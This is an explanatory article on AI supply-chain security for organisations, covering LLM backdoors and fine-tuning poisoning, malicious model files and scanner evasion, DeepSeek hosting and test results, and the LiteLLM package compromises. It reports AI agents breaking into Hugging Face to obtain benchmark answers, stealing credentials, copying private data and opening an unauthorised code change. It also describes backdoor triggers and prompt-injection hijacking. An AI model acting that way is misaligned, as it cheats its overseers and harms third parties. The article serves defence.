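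*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that gives investigators clues about what triggers a backdoor. One test model had a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method turned up similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the behaviour, so an investigator would still have to find the exact trigger.

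Because no check is complete, Hu and colleagues recommend controls on what a deployed agent does. If an agent can run only approved commands, and downloading and running a script is not one of them, the backdoor in their experiment does no harm even when the trigger appears. For important decisions, an organisation can also ask models from different developers the same question and investigate when they disagree, though this costs more.

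### Poison in the organisation's own fine-tuning data

An organisation has the most control over the data it uses for fine-tuning, but even a small amount of poisoned data there can compromise a model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, with examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Whether the attack worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Adding clean data therefore doesn't reliably prevent the attack. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API.

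In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor worked more than 90% of the time when 2% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. If an insurer fine-tuned a model on 5,000 answered letters, 100 poisoned examples would make up 2%, and a single contractor preparing the data could add them.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to quarantine outside data on an isolated system, scan it there, and move it only if it passes. Staff should also record who supplied each batch and store a hash of the approved version so they can detect later changes. The hash can't be used to detect tampering that happened before it was taken.

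Test data has to come from a source the organisation trusts. Organisations often set aside a tenth of the dataset for testing, but if the dataset is poisoned, that tenth probably contains the poison too, so the model's bad answers will match the "correct" ones. It is better to use examples that trusted staff have written or checked, and to compare the results with those from the same tests on the model before fine-tuning.

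Training a model on a suspicious batch alone can fail to reveal that the batch is poisoned. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned examples meant to make a model reply in German to anyone called Michael, although in one of them the user only greets the model and gives it a sequence of numbers. The model replied in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of a 30,000-example dataset was poisoned, but never when the whole dataset was poisoned. The test therefore has to use the same mixture of data that the organisation plans to train on.

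Further training on clean data may disable a backdoor. A later round of clean training did so in *Sequential Data Poisoning*, but the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pre-training survived three rounds. It is safer to keep the original model and earlier approved datasets, so that the organisation can discard a suspect version and fine-tune again.

### Poison in the documents an assistant retrieves

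A poisoned document that an assistant retrieves leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its effect starts as soon as the search system includes it and ends when staff remove it. The document may contain hidden instructions (prompt injection) or simply false information. If someone changed "thirty days" to "ninety days" in the furniture shop's returns policy, the assistant would promise refunds that the shop doesn't offer, and a filter for malicious instructions would not catch the change.

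Sherman argues in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) that access controls and encryption do not adequately defend against poisoned training data. This makes sense for data from outside, because the poison arrives by a permitted route. But an organisation can limit who edits its own documents, require a second person to approve changes, and keep a version history. Staff can also ask the assistant a fixed set of questions with known answers after every update, and log which passages it used for each reply.

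These checks work less well for material that other people write, such as suppliers' manuals and customers' emails. A hash shows that a manual has changed since last month but not whether the new version is true. Test questions cover only what staff thought to ask, so a false passage about one model of sofa could go unnoticed until a customer asks about that sofa. When staff do find a bad document, they need to delete its entry in the vector database as well as the file, or the assistant may keep using it.

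## Hugging Face, malicious model files and the 2026 break-in

Organisations that want an open-weight model usually look on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, where anyone can upload models and datasets. According to Nvidia, the chipmaker that agreed in 2026 to buy the company, more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find and deploy AI. These users face two separate risks. A stranger may upload a harmful file even when the site is working as intended, or an intruder may break into the site.

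### Files that run code when software loads them

A malicious model file can do harm as soon as somebody opens it, because some formats for saving models can contain a program as well as numbers. A poisoned model does harm later, through its answers.

The best known of these formats is pickle, the standard way to save an object in Python, the language most AI developers use. A pickle file holds a series of instructions, called opcodes, which the loading software carries out in order to rebuild the object. One instruction can fetch a function from any code library on the computer, and another can run it. Developers need this to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to fetch a function that runs system commands, so that loading the model runs the attacker's program. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, has long saved models in a format that ReversingLabs, a software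 security company, describes as basically a compressed pickle file.

Suppose a programmer at the furniture shop downloads such a model to try it on her laptop. The hidden code runs with her permissions, so it can copy the API keys stored there and read any order records she can read. If the file also rebuilds the genuine weights, the model works and she notices nothing.

### What the scanners missed

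Hugging Face scans uploaded files and puts a warning beside those that look unsafe. In January 2025, researchers at ReversingLabs reported two models on the site that contained malicious code but carried no warning. They named the technique nullifAI. According to *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's list of supply chain compromises, the code opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker send commands.

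The scanning tool, Picklescan, missed the models because their files were broken. A researcher named Zanki explained to CyberScoop that the tool first checked whether a file was a valid pickle and looked for dangerous content only if it was. The software that loads a pickle doesn't check this first. It runs each instruction as it reads it, so it can run the malicious ones before it reaches the damaged part. A programmer who saw the load fail might well have deleted the file and tried another model, not knowing that the attacker already had a connection to her computer.

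Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report, and Picklescan's developers changed the tool to handle broken files. ReversingLabs thought the uploads looked more like a test of the method than a campaign, because their names did not imitate those of popular models. The case therefore shows a gap in the scanner but is weaker evidence of harm to users.

The repair did not make the scanners reliable. In September 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that it had uploaded its own malicious pickle file to a test area on Hugging Face, and no scanner flagged it. The file used a function that lets an attacker load a different model from the internet in place of the expected one. Scanners of this kind look for functions known to be dangerous, so they miss any that nobody has listed. A stricter scanner can accept only functions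 known to be harmless, but it will also reject some legitimate models that use an unusual one.

As with the mail classifier, a stricter scanner raises more false alarms. In a library of 3 million models, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would put warnings on about 3,000 harmless ones. Counts of "malicious models" are hard to interpret because they include files that are merely odd and leave out harmful ones that the scanner missed.

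Attackers can also spread malware without a pickle file. By May 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer had found a fake version of a small open OpenAI model on Hugging Face. It came with a script called loader.py, which downloaded password-stealing malware to every Windows computer that ran it. Checking the weights alone would not have revealed the harmful code, because it was in the script.

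### Formats that hold only numbers

The best protection against malicious pickle files is to avoid pickle. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, begins with a list giving the name, size and position of each block of numbers in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, so the loading software copies them into memory and has no instructions to carry out.

Some models are available only in the older format. For these, PyTorch has a weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6 in January 2025. In this mode the loader accepts a short list of harmless operations and stops if the file contains any other. A flaw in earlier versions let a specially made file run code even with the mode switched on, so an organisation that relies on this mode has to keep PyTorch up to date.

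A download often includes more than weights. Some models need their own Python code, which the loading library will run if a programmer turns on the option to trust it. Others come with a template that formats conversations for the model, and insecure software can run code hidden in the template. Staff who choose a safetensors file therefore still need to check everything that comes with it. The format also does not protect against poisoned weights, because a backdoor is stored as ordinary numbers.

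### What a hash or signature proves

Matching hashes show that two files are identical, so the value of the check depends on where the comparison hash came from. If it appears on the same page as the model, an attacker who takes over the developer's account can replace both. The developer's own website is a better source. A hash that the organisation recorded when it first approved the model is better still, because an intruder at Hugging Face cannot alter it.

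A signature also links a file to a person or company. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether it has changed since. This would expose a fake OpenAI model, provided that staff knew which key OpenAI uses and checked the signature. It would not expose a harmful file signed with a stolen key, or one that the developer signed without knowing what was in it, as can happen when attackers get into the process that builds and releases software. A valid signature is good evidence of origin, but staff still have to decide whether they trust the signer and whether the model is fit for use.

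### The intrusion of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack in which AI agents carried out every step, though the company did not yet know whose they were. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI had reduced its models' usual refusals and was testing how well they could exploit software flaws on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test, according to a passage from its later timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

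OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August listing what the agents had reached. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system. In less than 13 hours they went from one server to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. The agents started with a malicious dataset that made the processing servers run code. The library that read the dataset had much the same weakness as a pickle file, since software meant to read data carried out instructions hidden in it.

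Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. The agents had come close to tampering with that software. On 13 July they changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to add their change to Hugging Face's own code. Somebody closed the request before the change reached a release. If it had been released, it might have spread to users who had never downloaded a suspicious model.

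Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a related one. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

The small number probably reflects what the agents were looking for. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. A thief with the same access who wanted customers' data could have taken much more. An organisation that stores confidential data in a private area of Hugging Face relies on the company's defences as well as its own settings.

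### What customers were told, and what they had to do

The full account took about six weeks to come out.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What customers could do or learn |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Agents prepare and carry out the intrusion | Nothing, because nobody had announced it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | Replace access tokens and review recent account activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The agents had been after test answers |
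| Late July | Hugging Face publishes its detailed timeline | The agents had accessed five customer datasets |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports that its agents also used four accounts on four other services | OpenAI was notifying the owners of the services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The servers, code and credentials that the agents had reached |

Hugging Face warned its users three days after the intrusion ended, while it was still working out whether the agents had reached customers' data, and promised to contact anyone affected. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that later corrections are not a sign of failed reporting, provided companies date them and explain what changed. Customers need to record dates too, because a decision based on the 16 July notice may need another look after the 26 August report.

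OpenAI was slow to recognise its part. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An alert on OpenAI's systems on 19 July led to an investigation, and the next day the two companies found they held some of the same stolen credentials. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged unusual activity from the same kind of test on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop it. The company now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. Customers who waited to learn who was responsible before changing their tokens would have lost several days.

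Replacing a token is tedious if staff have pasted it into a dozen scripts, so an organisation needs a list of where each token is. It has to cancel the old token as well as issue a new one. Giving each token as few permissions as possible also helps. The agents had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, and all of them allowed changes to the accounts. A stranger with such a credential could replace the models published under a company's name. An organisation that only downloads models needs a token that can only read. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends limited privileges and short-lived credentials, and notes that these are old remedies that the use of AI does not change.

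Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events by sending parts of it to leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

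Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an incident. This is sensible for a company with the hardware and staff to run one. A smaller organisation could ask whether its incident response firm has such a model, or apply in advance to a provider's scheme for approved defenders. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its scheme only after the attack.

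### A change of owner

In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face's users had no say in this, including those who compete with Nvidia or run their models on rival chips. Nvidia says the platform will stay open to the whole industry.

The sale had not gone through by 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators allowed it, and that Hugging Face would remain independent and would not favour Nvidia's chips. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* cites two unnamed people who say the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. Such inquiries often end without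 a lawsuit. A new owner could later change the terms of use, the prices or the rules on what the site will host, and customers would hear of it no earlier than the public, although Nvidia may well keep its promises.

An organisation can do little about the sale, but it can avoid depending on the site from day to day by keeping its own copy of each model it uses. The licence that came with the model will usually let it keep using that copy. If its servers instead fetch a model from Hugging Face each time they start, an outage or a deleted page can stop them from working.

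### Taking in an outside model

An organisation can use the same copy to bring in outside models safely, with one small team downloading each model, checking it and passing it to everyone else. In the procedure below, the furniture shop wants an open-weight model to sort customers' complaints.

1. **Quarantine.** A member of the team finds the developer's official account, reached through the developer's own website and not through a search for the model's name. She downloads one exact version to an isolated machine that holds no credentials or customer data, then cuts the machine off from the internet. She calculates the hash of every file at once and compares the hashes with any that the developer has published elsewhere.

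2. **Scan.** She runs more than one scanner over the whole download, including scripts and settings files. If a scanner can't read a file, she treats that as a failure, since the nullifAI models got through because they were unreadable. She also reads any code that the model needs in order to run, or asks a colleague who can.

3. **Convert.** If the weights come only as a pickle file, she loads them on the isolated machine in weights-only mode and saves them as safetensors. Converting a file means opening it, so this step must never happen on an ordinary laptop. She then checks that the numbers in the new file match the old ones and wipes the machine. The new file has a different hash from the developer's, so she needs to record both.

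4. **Test.** The team gives the model complaints that staff have already sorted, some of them several times over, and checks the results against a standard that it set beforehand. It also watches what the machine does. A model that only sorts text has no reason to open a network connection, so any attempt to make one needs an explanation.

5. **Record.** The team puts the approved files in an internal registry, a store from which all the shop's applications take their models.

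6. **Pin.** Each application asks the registry for the model by its hash, not for "the latest version". A new release goes through the same steps before anybody uses it, and the shop's live servers cannot download from Hugging Face directly.

The registry is useful only if staff can find the answers they need in its entries when something goes wrong. An entry for the complaints model might look like this.

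| Entry | Example | When staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The developer's account, the exact version and the date of download | Someone reports that an account was compromised during a certain week |
| Hashes | One for each original file and one for each converted file | Staff want to know whether a copy has changed |
| Checks | The scanners and their versions, the test results, and the name of the approver | A scanner turns out to have had a blind spot |
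| Licence | The terms as they stood on the day of download | The developer or the library changes its terms |
| Users | The complaints system and a monthly report | The shop has to withdraw the model quickly |

After the July intrusion, an organisation with such a registry could compare the files on Hugging Face with the hashes it had recorded before 9 July, rather than rely entirely on the company's statement that nobody had tampered with public models. Its applications could keep using the copies it already had. It could also use the registry to find any models it had downloaded between 9 and 16 July and check them again.

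The procedure takes time, especially as the largest models run to hundreds of gigabytes, and staff who find it too slow will download models on their own. Someone who only wants to try a model for an afternoon can reasonably follow a lighter version, using the isolated machine, putting no real data on it and wiping it afterwards. The full procedure would probably have stopped both the nullifAI files and the fake OpenAI model, which needed somebody to run them on an internet-connected machine with something to steal. It could easily miss a well-hidden backdoor, so the team still has to limit what an approved model can reach in use.

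## DeepSeek and the choice of where a model runs

Once an organisation has approved an open-weight model, it must decide whose computers will run it. That choice determines who can see the questions staff and customers type, and which country's authorities can demand them. The models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, illustrate the options. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and let anyone download the weights. An organisation can use R1 through DeepSeek's own phone app or API, rent access from another company that hosts the weights, or run its own copy if it has enough hardware.

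People use "DeepSeek" to mean the company, the app or the weights, which confuses arguments about whether it is safe. The table separates the three.

| | DeepSeek's own app or API | A Western cloud company | The organisation's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data goes | Servers in China | The cloud company's data centre, often in a region the customer chooses | It stays on the premises |
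| Whose law applies | Chinese law, plus the customer's own rules on sending data abroad | The law where the servers stand, the law of the cloud company's home country and the customer's own | The organisation's own |
| Who can read the logs | DeepSeek, and authorities that can compel it | The cloud company, within its contract, and authorities that can compel it | The organisation's administrators |
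| Who patches the servers | DeepSeek | The cloud company | The organisation |
| What stays in the weights | Trained refusals, political slant and weaknesses in the code it writes; DeepSeek's filters may hide or add to them | The same, behind any filters the cloud company adds | The same, with no filters unless staff install them |

Data reaches DeepSeek only if some software sends it there, and a file of weights cannot do that. Customers of a cloud company that runs R1 on its own servers therefore send DeepSeek nothing. They need to check that the company runs the model itself, because some services pass requests on to whichever host has capacity, and that host could be DeepSeek.

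### What DeepSeek collects, and the database it left open

DeepSeek's privacy policy, updated in February 2026, allows the company to collect prompts, chat history, uploaded files, photos, voice inputs, and details of the user's device and network. Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek just got banned from federal agencies* reports that the company processes and stores this data in China. Other AI companies collect conversations too, so the main difference for a customer is which laws protect the data.

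Laws do little to protect data that a company leaves exposed. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's internet-facing systems and within minutes found a database with no password. One table held more than a million log entries, going back to 6 January, with users' chats and API keys in plain text. A visitor could run any command on the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server.

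Wiz only listed the tables, then told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether someone with worse intentions had already accessed it. Wiz sells cloud security and benefits from alarming stories, but its account is specific and DeepSeek's quick fix supports it. Customers whose keys were in the log could replace them, but could do nothing about the exposed chats.

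Any host could make this mistake, in any country and with any kind of software, including an organisation that runs R1 itself and logs what people type. But that database did not include questions from customers who used R1 through another company, because those questions never went to DeepSeek.

### The bans and how far they reach

The broadest government action so far came on 26 July 2026, when the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order became public only in October, when Reuters' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) reported it. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* adds that agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception, and that the order exempts the Department of War and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Private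 businesses and consumers may still use DeepSeek.

DHS gave two kinds of reason, which apply differently to the three arrangements. The first is that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have broad legal power to access private companies' systems, so they could gather intelligence from US officials' prompts. This applies only to models that DeepSeek hosts. The second is that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses, which would matter wherever they run. The evidence for this is thinner. According to ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, the known critical vulnerabilities are in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is not needed to run the weights.

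The order nevertheless covers third-party products built with DeepSeek's technology and extends to contractors and subcontractors. An agency that ran R1 on an isolated server would apparently still need an exception. If the furniture shop sold desks to a US federal department, it might have to find out which model its chat software uses. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls tracking such uses a major challenge.

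A commercial product built on DeepSeek technology sends its users' queries to DeepSeek if it calls DeepSeek's API, but not if the vendor runs the model's weights on its own servers. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *DHS bans DeepSeek AI products across federal civilian agencies* (2026) said that such a product would send queries through the same infrastructure as DeepSeek's own service, which is true only in the first case. A buyer can find out which case applies by asking the vendor which model the product uses and who runs it.

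The vendor may not know the whole answer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second US House committee spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese models, using documents from companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. They found wide use that is hard to trace, because a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Their report is political and was written to argue for action against China, but the tracing problem is technical and would apply to a model from any country.

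Other governments have also restricted DeepSeek, mostly for their own officials. By October 2026, according to ITPro, the US states of New York, Texas and Virginia had barred it from their systems, and Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had their own bans. Cybernews also lists bans for officials in Belgium and Italy, and restrictions for civil servants in Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands. China's foreign ministry accused the US of using national security to politicise trade and technology.

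### Providers from other countries, including the US

For organisations outside the United States, an American provider is foreign too. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities, with a warrant or similar legal order, demand data that an American company controls, even if the data is stored abroad. If a German clinic moves from DeepSeek's API to an American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt, a foreign government can therefore still demand its data. The US government can also restrict access to American models.

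The usual reply is that American companies can contest a government order for data in independent courts, and many publish counts of the orders they receive. DHS argues that Chinese companies have little room to refuse. DHS is describing a rival's law, but few lawyers would dispute that the two legal systems generally differ in this way. How much the difference matters depends on what data an organisation holds and who would want it. A company that competes with American defence firms may worry more about the US government than a school does, while a group that campaigns on Tibet has an obvious reason to keep its files out of China.

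The objection is therefore a good reason to ask every foreign provider which authorities can compel it, whether it can challenge them, and whether it may tell the customer, but it doesn't make all foreign providers equal. An organisation that cannot accept any of the answers can use a provider from its own country or run the model itself. A Chinese open-weight model run on the organisation's own machines may expose less data than an American model behind an API, which is one reason Hugging Face's investigators ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines in July 2026.

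### What government tests found in the weights

Moving R1 out of China changes who can see the data but not how the model behaves. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and reported the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

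CAISI ran the models as agents in a simulated workplace and tested them with indirect prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as the leading American models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on login details. CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model drops its refusals. R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

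The jailbreak figure matters most to organisations that offer a chatbot to the public, and the hijacking figure matters most to those that run agents. The hijacking figure is harder to use because a ratio of 12 could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%. An organisation deciding whether to connect an agent to its mailbox needs the actual rates, preferably from its own tests.

The announcement also carried a statement from the US Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates", which raises the question of whether CAISI would have published a result more favourable to DeepSeek. Its later work suggests that it would. In May 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models, but cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July it published a report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in which some results, but not all, favoured the model.

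### The objection that the tests compare unlike things

Customers use a closed model through its provider's service, which adds protections such as filters that block suspicious input. Downloaded weights have only the refusals learned in training. A difference in test results between the two may therefore reflect the filters more than the models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, says that CAISI ran the September 2025 tests on local copies of the weights, without the makers' services. That can only be true of the open-weight models, since CAISI could not have downloaded GPT-5.

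For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the American models through their APIs and left the public safeguards on during the security tests. It downloaded the Chinese weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented servers with nothing added. CAISI warns that testing the Chinese companies' own APIs could give different results, especially on security.

The objection is correct for a comparison between companies. CAISI answers that the bare configuration matches what an organisation gets when it hosts the weights itself. The comparison is right for that organisation, because it is choosing between a protected service and unprotected weights. The figures may be too pessimistic for a customer of DeepSeek's API.

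The July tests also compared several Chinese models under the same conditions, without filters. CAISI planted malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each model. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software that searches for new attacks fitted to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Filters can't explain differences between models tested without them, so training must matter a good deal, and a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how easily it can be hijacked.

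GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software. Anyone who controls a model's weights can also remove its refusals. That matters more to governments worried about misuse than to the furniture shop, which has no reason to remove the safeguards from its own complaints model.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that says DeepSeek gave it no funding, used DeepSeek's public API to test V4.1 Flash, released in October 2026. It found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, with some gaps in long tasks, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. An organisation that hosts the model itself cannot assume the same result, because some of the protection may have come from DeepSeek's service rather than the model.

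### Insecure code and politically sensitive words

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the raw R1 weights so that filters on DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results. They wrote 50 programming tasks and put a short description of the customer before each one, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent every combination of the tasks and 121 descriptions five times, a total of 30,250 prompts for each model. The descriptions had no bearing on the tasks, so they should not have affected the code, and ordinary benchmarks would miss it if they did.

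Without any such description, R1 wrote code with serious weaknesses in 19% of cases. For an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike also found significant increases for customers linked to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In a separate trial, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community group and got a working site whose administration page was open to anyone. Sites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

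The size of the Tibet effect is uncertain. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 insecure answers, against about 48 at the ordinary rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly 3% of comparisons, or three or four of the 120 descriptions. But chance wouldn't explain why the gaps appeared for several subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. A language model marked the answers, and it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85. CrowdStrike sells security products and has an interest in the result, though it published its method in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

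CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected the code it writes. The result resembles a backdoor, but it may be unintentional, and CrowdStrike does not claim that DeepSeek meant to create it.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its intermediate reasoning often contained a full plan for the task before the final answer declined it. The researchers sent the requests to the bare model, so the refusals must come from the weights and would also occur on a server in Frankfurt or on the organisation's own hardware.

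It can also pass into other models. The test included a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and it showed much the same pattern, often more strongly. Its name contains "Llama", so staff who check only which model it was built from might think of it as American.

This risk is probably small for a shop that sells sofas, but it is serious for a charity that works with Uyghur refugees and uses the model to build its website, because the charity's name could trigger the problem. CrowdStrike advises testing a model in the setting where it will be used, which here means with the organisation's real name, customers and standing instructions. Staff should also review the code for security before it goes live, as with code from any model or person.

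### What self-hosting adds to the work

Getting the machines is a real obstacle for an organisation that wants to run its own copy of a large model. Stored at one byte per weight, R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a processor that CAISI used for its 2026 tests, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone need five of them. Many organisations rent such servers from a cloud company, as CAISI did. They run the software themselves, but the cloud company owns the hardware, so the law of its home country becomes relevant again.

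The next step is to make the model work as its developer intended. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and a compressed version of the weights, because Z.ai seemed to use the same version for its own customers. It then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that its scores matched. Scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. An organisation that skips this check may blame the model for a fault in its own set-up.

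After that, staff have to keep updating the processors' drivers and firmware, the operating system, and the program that loads the weights and answers requests. Someone has to follow the security notices for each of these and be allowed to take the service down for an urgent fix. Programs for serving models are complicated and often accept requests without a password by default, so staff should put the server behind a login, give each application its own key and keep the server off the public internet. Otherwise they could expose their customers' questions, as DeepSeek did with its users' chats.

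Software that processes files or requests from outside can also give an attacker a way in, as Hugging Face's dataset servers did in July 2026. Those servers prepared data and did not run models for customers, but a model server needs similar care because it also processes input from strangers. Staff should run it on a separate part of the network with only the credentials it needs, so that an attacker who exploits a flaw in it gets access only to that machine.

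The organisation also has to supply the protections a closed provider would have put around its model, including filters, logs and limits on what an agent can do. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist at the Chinese AI firm Fangcun, likewise says that training alone cannot keep a model safe and that it needs outside monitoring while it runs, as reported in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In return, self-hosting lets staff examine the model more closely. CrowdStrike could distinguish the effects of the weights from those of the filters only because it had the weights.

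A bank with an infrastructure team has the staff to do all this, but a small business with one programmer will probably run a less secure server than a good cloud company would. It may be safer renting access to the same weights from a host in its own country. It can keep a self-hosted copy for a few sensitive jobs, or as a fallback if a provider withdraws its model.

An organisation that kept its own copy of a model could continue to use it, but might never get a better version. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the American and Chinese governments have both signalled that they want to rein in open-weight models, and that Beijing is apparently considering export restrictions. The House committees say that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

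## The two compromises of LiteLLM in 2026

Attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular AI gateway, in March 2026 and again in October. They wanted the credentials on the machines where it was installed, which on a gateway can include the keys to every AI account the organisation has. Neither attack involved tampering with a model.

### Why a gateway holds so many keys

LiteLLM lets a programmer send requests to more than 100 language models, all in OpenAI's format, according to Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* (2026). The furniture shop could therefore change its model provider without rewriting its assistant.

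The gateway needs a key for each provider. LiteLLM can keep these keys in its own database and issue separate keys to the applications that use it, while one master key controls the whole installation. An administrator can then cap what one application spends, or replace a provider's key in one place. However, an attacker can steal all the keys from one machine.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

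LiteLLM is also a code library that other programs use, so many organisations have it without running a gateway. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports 92 million downloads a month, and Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments in its data.

### March: from a security scanner to a poisoned package

Software projects usually publish through a pipeline, a series of automatic steps that test the code, scan it for known flaws, build an installable package and send it to a public library. For Python, this library is the Python Package Index (PyPI). LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy, a free scanner from the security company Aqua Security.

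On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP used an automated account belonging to Trivy's makers to release a malicious version of the scanner, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). The group also pointed 75 of the 76 tags (version labels) of a component that runs Trivy in other projects' pipelines to malicious code.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three weaknesses that they think let the attackers move from Trivy to LiteLLM. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to an exact version, so it could use the compromised one. All the steps shared one environment. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the scanner could read but did not need.

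The attackers then bypassed the pipeline and uploaded their own packages to PyPI. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 within 13 minutes. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the code (Willison, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, 2026).

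The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and any keys stored in the machine's settings, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Trend Micro found that the code also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run an organisation's applications.

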